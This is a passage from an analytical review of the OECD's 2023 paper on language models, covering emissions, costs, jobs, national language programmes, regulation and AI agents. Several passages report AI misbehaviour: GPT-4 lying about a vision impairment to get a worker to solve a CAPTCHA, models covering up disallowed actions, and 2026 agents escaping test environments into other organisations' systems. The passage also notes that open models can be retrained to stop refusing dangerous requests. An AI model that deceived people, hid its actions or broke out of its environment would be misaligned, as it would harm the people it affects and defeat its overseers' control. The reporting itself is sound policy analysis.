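Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, which had an interest in a low estimate. But they set out each step, and they thank Strubell for suggestions on the draft. They also complain that the popular press had mistaken the search for a single training run. The OECD cites their paper but repeats the mistake. It then adds that they found the estimate "88 times lower", so readers would conclude that a training run emitted 3.2 tonnes, when it emitted about a tenth of a tonne.

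The OECD correctly reports a separate estimate of 552 tonnes for GPT-3. The estimate is based on 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and the average American power mix, because the data centre's actual mix was not public. But the incorrect figure of 284 tonnes for the 2017 Transformer exaggerates the footprint of early models and hides how fast it grew. Readers who compare the two figures will think GPT-3 emitted about twice as much carbon as the Transformer, when the true ratio is over 6,000.

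Training is also only part of the total. Patterson and colleagues quote an estimate by the chip maker NVIDIA that 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing goes into using models. The OECD paper has little evidence on this use beyond a Google study and one expert's guess, reported in *Wired*, that language models could make a web search need up to five times as much computing. Google found that machine learning took less than 15% of its data centres' energy from 2019 to 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so the figure is a poor guide to present demand. The International Energy Agency's special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* is a better source, because its team modelled data-centre demand directly.

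### Training costs and market concentration

The OECD puts the cost of training GPT-3 at USD 4.6 million and attributes this to "a 2020 study", but the source it cites is an article on a technology blog. The figure is plausible. The computing that Patterson and colleagues report for GPT-3 comes to about 3.5 million hours on one NVIDIA V100 chip. Strubell and colleagues list rental prices of USD 0.74 to USD 2.48 an hour for that chip, which would put the cost between USD 2.6 million and USD 8.8 million.

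That figure covers only the final training run. Strubell's team checked the logs of one of their own projects and found 4,789 training jobs over six months. A single job would have cost at most USD 175 in rented computing, and the whole project at least USD 103,000. The OECD's other cost figures come from the company AI21 Labs. The paper gives a range of USD 80,000 to 1.6 million for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but doesn't explain that the low figure is for one run and the high one includes repeated runs to find good settings.

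The OECD infers from these costs that "a few large companies could continue to dominate the market", but it cites no market data. The inference is reasonable for companies that train large models from scratch, and Strubell's team had similarly feared that universities would be shut out of research. The inference is weaker for companies that only use the models, because a small firm can adapt an existing one, as the OECD itself says.

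### Jobs and data labelling

The OECD expects language models to automate both routine tasks, such as transcription, and skilled work, and names programmers as a well-paid group at risk. Its evidence is OECD workplace case studies and a list of five coding tools. It doesn't estimate how many jobs might be lost, or when.

Annex B is no more definite about whether GPT-3 could automate tasks that people do. The answer on its form is "TBD", although workers are listed elsewhere on the form as affected because the model "could lead to automation of some tasks".

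The OECD's discussion moves too quickly from automated tasks to lost jobs. A model can take over many of a worker's tasks long before the employer cuts the job. Weidinger and colleagues had also pointed out that automation can make some jobs worse without ending them.

One of the paper's better additions is its passage on "ghost workers", the people who label training data and rate answers, often for low pay and on insecure terms. Because supply chains are long, even a well-meaning company may not know who did the work. The OECD gives no wages or numbers, so the passage doesn't show how large the problem is.

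### Will machine-made text spoil the training data?

The OECD warns of a "vicious cycle" in which models fill the internet with poor text and later models learn from it. It cites no study, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those texts, the word may be lost permanently. Rare features disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform with each round.

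The example assumes that a model is trained only on AI-generated text, but developers can keep older human text and filter new text. They also produce artificial data on purpose, which the OECD recommends on the same page as a way to fill gaps in datasets. Small languages are probably more exposed than English because they have less human text. The 2026 finding on state media also points to a danger the OECD missed, which is that the text that skews a model's answers can come from people with an interest in the result.

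### What is missing

Copyright is the most surprising gap. The executive summary warns that training data may include protected works and that models may produce "rights-infringing information", but the chapter on risks doesn't discuss the issue, including whether developers need permission to train on a book or who owns what a model writes. People were already debating these questions at the time. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot, a coding tool that the OECD lists among its "impressive" examples.

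The OECD also doesn't mention biological weapons. Weidinger and colleagues at least listed computer code for weapon systems among malicious uses, but the OECD's version of their list omits it while retaining malware.

The paper covers false statements that a model makes by mistake and lies that people use a model to spread, but not deception by the models themselves. Lindsey now lists "attempts to cover up disallowed actions" and cyberattacks on real people and systems among the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other AI systems.

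Weidinger's decision to leave out abilities that seemed years away helps to explain both gaps, but it no longer justified them by April 2023. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety document published with the model that March, discussed the risk of it helping with biological and chemical weapons. It also described a test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, to get him to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. The OECD added GPT-4's exam results to its paper but left out both the weapons risk and the test.

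## What did the paper ask of governments, and what has followed?

The first chapter of the OECD's 2023 paper, its most concrete, lists what 25 countries were doing to make language models work in their own languages. English made up 38% of the language resources on Hugging Face, followed by Spanish, German and French. The figure is only a rough guide because it seems to come from a count of datasets, in which a short word list counts the same as a vast collection of web pages. The OECD also notes that the site under-reports Chinese.

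### National language programmes

If a word appears only three times in a model's training data, the model can learn little about which words usually surround it. The Danish Gigaword Project, one of the OECD's examples, is assembling the first dataset with more than a billion Danish words. Assuming about 1.5 tokens per word and using the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a billion words are enough to train a model with 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size.

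Developers work around the shortage of text in a small language by also training the model on languages with more text, so that it can apply what it learns from them to the small one. The OECD describes this method but notes that multilingual models can be less accurate for particular languages. In a study it cites, the French model CamemBERT beat multilingual models on most tasks. Governments that want good results in their own language therefore have a reason to pay for text in it.

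| Country | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | EUR 1.1 billion, planned by early 2026 | Spanish and the country's co-official languages |
| Israel | USD 55 million | Datasets, speech recognition and large models for Hebrew and Arabic |
| Norway | NOK 10 million a year from 2010, plus NOK 9 million in 2019 | A national bank of speech and text |
| Denmark | EUR 4 million, promised in 2021 | A Danish language resource |

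These sums are hard to compare because Spain's is a target that includes private investment, while Norway's is mostly an annual budget. The OECD also gives no measure of what the money achieved.

By April 2026, the Spanish government had given EUR 3.4 million to the Galician part of ALIA, its national programme for open language models, according to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026). That part of the programme had produced very large collections of Galician text and several open models. Spain's secretary of state for AI called this a success and promised more money, but she was judging her own government's programme. A test against the big commercial models would be better evidence.

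Euronews' *La IA en español despega con más de 19.000 modelos abiertos* (2026) reports more than 19,000 open models that handle Spanish. That figure is a poor measure of Spain's spending, because developers anywhere can release such a model. Galician models are a better test of public funding, because companies have much less reason to pay for them.

The gap between English and other languages has not closed. Organisations interviewed for the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) still named weaker performance outside English as a barrier, according to Park's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. They also complained of a "tokenisation tax", which arises because programs split text in many languages into more tokens than the same text in English, and providers usually charge by the token.

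### The advice and its wording

The advice to governments is scattered across the paper's third chapter. Its wording varies a lot in firmness.

| Advice | The OECD's words | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control and standards | Policy makers "must encourage all actors" | The strongest verb, but the duty is only to encourage |
| Conditions for public purchases | "establishing minimum requirements in public procurement" | One item in a list of possible mechanisms |
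| Disclosure of AI use | "disclosing when they are being used" | Part of a description of transparency, addressed to nobody |
| Right to challenge a result | People "should be able to challenge the outcome" | A clear aim without a procedure |
| Risk management | "Four steps can help" | An optional method |
| Benchmarks | More "are called for" | A need, with nobody named to pay for it |
| Skills and social dialogue | "Governments should empower people" | A direct request to governments |
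| International standards | "important for interoperability" | A statement of their value |

The four steps are to define the system's scope, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. A housing office that wants a chatbot would first decide which questions it may answer and who will rely on it. The office would consider how a wrong answer could harm one tenant, tenants as a group, and society. It might pass all questions about eviction to staff, and it would make someone responsible for repeating these steps when the chatbot changes.

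The line on procurement is probably the most useful in the table, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system that comes without test results, often without waiting for a new law. But the OECD covers the idea in half a sentence and gives no example of such a requirement.

The OECD was right to call for benchmarks in 2023, and that call is still unmet. Its example was GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to explain that current tests often fail to predict how a system will perform in real use because some models get inflated scores and test conditions can differ a lot from real ones.

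The paper sets no priorities or deadlines and doesn't estimate what its advice would cost, so an official who could fund only two of these measures could not learn from it which two to choose. But the OECD was writing for 38 member governments with different legal systems, and a right to challenge an automated decision works differently in each. Their delegates had to approve the paper, which was meant to inform them and could hardly set them deadlines.

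This defence is reasonable for the deadlines but weak for the rest. The OECD routinely compares what countries spend with what they get, and ranking measures by the strength of the evidence would not have bound anyone. Governments also had less time than the paper's relaxed tone implied. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures in Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026).

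### Open models

The OECD calls opening access to language models "promising but risky". Open access lets people and organisations without much money use and adapt a model, and lets a large community find and correct its errors. It also lets malicious users look for weaknesses to exploit. The OECD gives no advice on when a developer should publish a model.

The paper bases its argument about security on open-source software, where a programmer can find a faulty line and release a correction. This method works less well for language models because a fault may be spread over billions of parameters, with no single line to correct. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a user can retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

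Publishing models also has real benefits, as the Galician models show, so the decision to publish should depend on what a particular model can do, a distinction the OECD doesn't make. A modest model for a small language carries very little risk, but publication can't be undone if a model could help to build a weapon.

### Two styles of regulation

In 2023 the OECD contrasted "horizontal" regulation, one law for AI in all sectors, with "vertical" regulation, in which each sector has its own rules. It classed the approaches of Canada and the European Union as horizontal, and those of the United States and the United Kingdom as vertical. A horizontal law covers both a bank's chatbot and a hospital's, while under the vertical approach the financial regulator oversees one and the health regulator the other. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector and does not fit easily into either approach,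 a problem the OECD listed as an open question.

The draft EU AI Act that the OECD described would have placed duties on providers of general-purpose systems that counted as high-risk. The final law, in force since August 2024, has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Developers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many as were used to train Chinchilla.

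An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as systems that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Canada's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, so only one of the OECD's two horizontal examples has become law.

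The contrast is also now too simple. By July 2026, Tiedrich was distinguishing the EU and China, which regulate AI in different ways, from the United States and some other countries, which prefer tools they think will do more for innovation. These governments disagree about how much to regulate as well as how to divide up the rules.

### Should language models act directly?

In its 2023 paper, the OECD asks whether powerful language models "should be able to take actions directly". Its examples are sending emails, making purchases and posting on social media, which it contrasts with the models' use at the time as "passive question-answering systems". It doesn't answer the question, adding only that "guardrails may be called for" without describing any.

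The question sensibly appears under accountability. If an employee sends an email that a model drafted, the employee is responsible for it. If the model sends the email itself, the blame for a mistake could fall on the person who set the task, the company that connected the model to the mailbox, or the developer.

Constantly supervising models uses up much of the time they save, which is the argument for letting them act on their own. If an office's AI agent prepares 1,000 payments a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes more than eight hours. If nearly all the payments are correct, the clerk will probably stop looking carefully anyway. But an unsupervised agent's mistake takes effect before anyone sees it, and the agent may repeat it hundreds of times.

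A single yes or no would therefore be a poor rule. Much depends on whether someone can undo the action. A wrong calendar entry takes a minute to fix, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

The launch post omits the question but argues, as the paper does not, that even "passive" systems affect the world through people, by changing their opinions, giving them bad medical advice or persuading them to do something. It adds that political leaders and dictators also exercise their power mainly through language. This is correct, and it means that a ban on direct action would not make a model harmless. But a person who reads bad advice can still reject it, while a bank's computer that receives a valid payment order usually can't. The OECD's rating of GPT-3 as having "low autonomy" relied on such a person being between the model and any action.

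### AI agents in 2026

Companies acted without waiting for governments. Some of the best evidence on what they do comes from the HAIP Reporting Framework, under which organisations voluntarily report how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) explains that the OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and published a simpler version that includes questions about agents in May 2026. Organisations submitted 25 reports under the first version in 2025, and 31 organisations reported under the new one between June and September 2026.

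*Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reports that 26 of those 31 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they handle agents in risk management throughout a system's life. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

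The last figure is the most worrying. A model poses a much larger risk with access to a bank account than with access to a calendar, so testing the model alone misses much of the danger. One very small company among the 31 routinely checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action", which is the question the OECD raised in 2023.

The organisations reported all these figures themselves, and those that volunteer are probably more careful than most. Even so, six of the 26 report no specific practice for identifying agent risks, though some may have one they didn't mention.

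The OECD's interview study of September 2026 goes into more detail. One of its four authors, Luis Aranda, co-wrote the analysis in the 2023 paper. The study covers 25 organisations in 11 countries, none of which reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, 2026). Many let an agent work alone up to a fixed point, where a person has to approve the next step. They mostly use agents where they can check the result and mistakes are limited or reversible.

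Two uses in Park's summary match the OECD's examples from 2023. In customer service, agents draft replies that staff correct and send. Other agents help shoppers from product search through to payment. Organisations commonly require a person's approval for payments and deleting data. Their answer to the 2023 question, for now, is to let models act but stop them before any irreversible step.

The study is weaker evidence than "none of 25" suggests. The OECD contacted 74 organisations, and about two thirds did not take part. Nine of the 25 are Japanese, and two of the authors work at a Tokyo centre. Few companies would tell the OECD that they leave their agents unchecked, and the authors present the results as the organisations' views and did not measure any effects.

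In 2026, agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped from their test environments, as Régis and colleagues note, and some entered other organisations' systems. Approval points offer little protection in such cases, because they cover only the actions the designers know an agent can take. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

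### What came after, and what the paper caused

Much of what the OECD discussed in 2023 has since happened in some form, but that doesn't make the paper the cause.

| Later step | Date | Connection with the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| OECD paper on generative AI | September 2023 | Karine Perset co-wrote both |
| OECD incidents monitor | November 2023 | The OECD was already building it |
| Revised AI Principles | May 2024 | Same organisation and subject, but no demonstrated link |
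| EU AI Act | Proposed in 2021, in force in 2024 | The proposal is two years older |
| Canada's AI bill | Introduced in 2022, lapsed in 2025 | The bill is older |
| HAIP Reporting Framework | February 2025 | The G7 asked for it |

The September 2023 paper, *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, is the most direct continuation. It covers images and sound as well as text, and it discusses copyright, which the April paper had left out of its chapter on risks.

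The incidents monitor collects press reports of harm from AI systems. The OECD hoped that it would "start building the evidence base" on safety, and Régis and colleagues link to its entry on the escaped agents. The monitor helps find cases but can't show how common they are, because it leaves out harms that journalists miss and doesn't count the times a system worked properly. Régis and colleagues say that governments still lack the evidence to estimate many AI risks. In their guide, they advise governments to make society less vulnerable and stop harm from spreading, without waiting for good estimates. This is a change from the four steps of 2023, which depend on assessing the risks first.

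Another proposal was a Global Challenge on Digital Trust, a competition for ways to counter AI-generated disinformation. In April 2023 the OECD and its partners were still "discussing the possibility". They announced it later that year as the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI.

Of the developments that followed, the 2023 paper is most likely to have influenced the 2024 revision of the AI Principles. The revised text mentions misinformation and disinformation and calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. Both changes fit the paper's concerns about disinformation and models that nobody can constrain. But these concerns were widespread by then, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

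The OECD's influence on the EU AI Act is easier to document, but it came from work other than the 2023 paper. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one the OECD adopted for its Principles in November 2023, and the Act's preamble calls for alignment with international organisations. *Bridging frameworks*, a 2026 article on the OECD.AI blog, describes a newer connection to the EU's rules through the HAIP reports. Governments have taken up the OECD's definitions and reporting scheme, which they could use directly, while the 2023 paper offered them nothing as easy to adopt.
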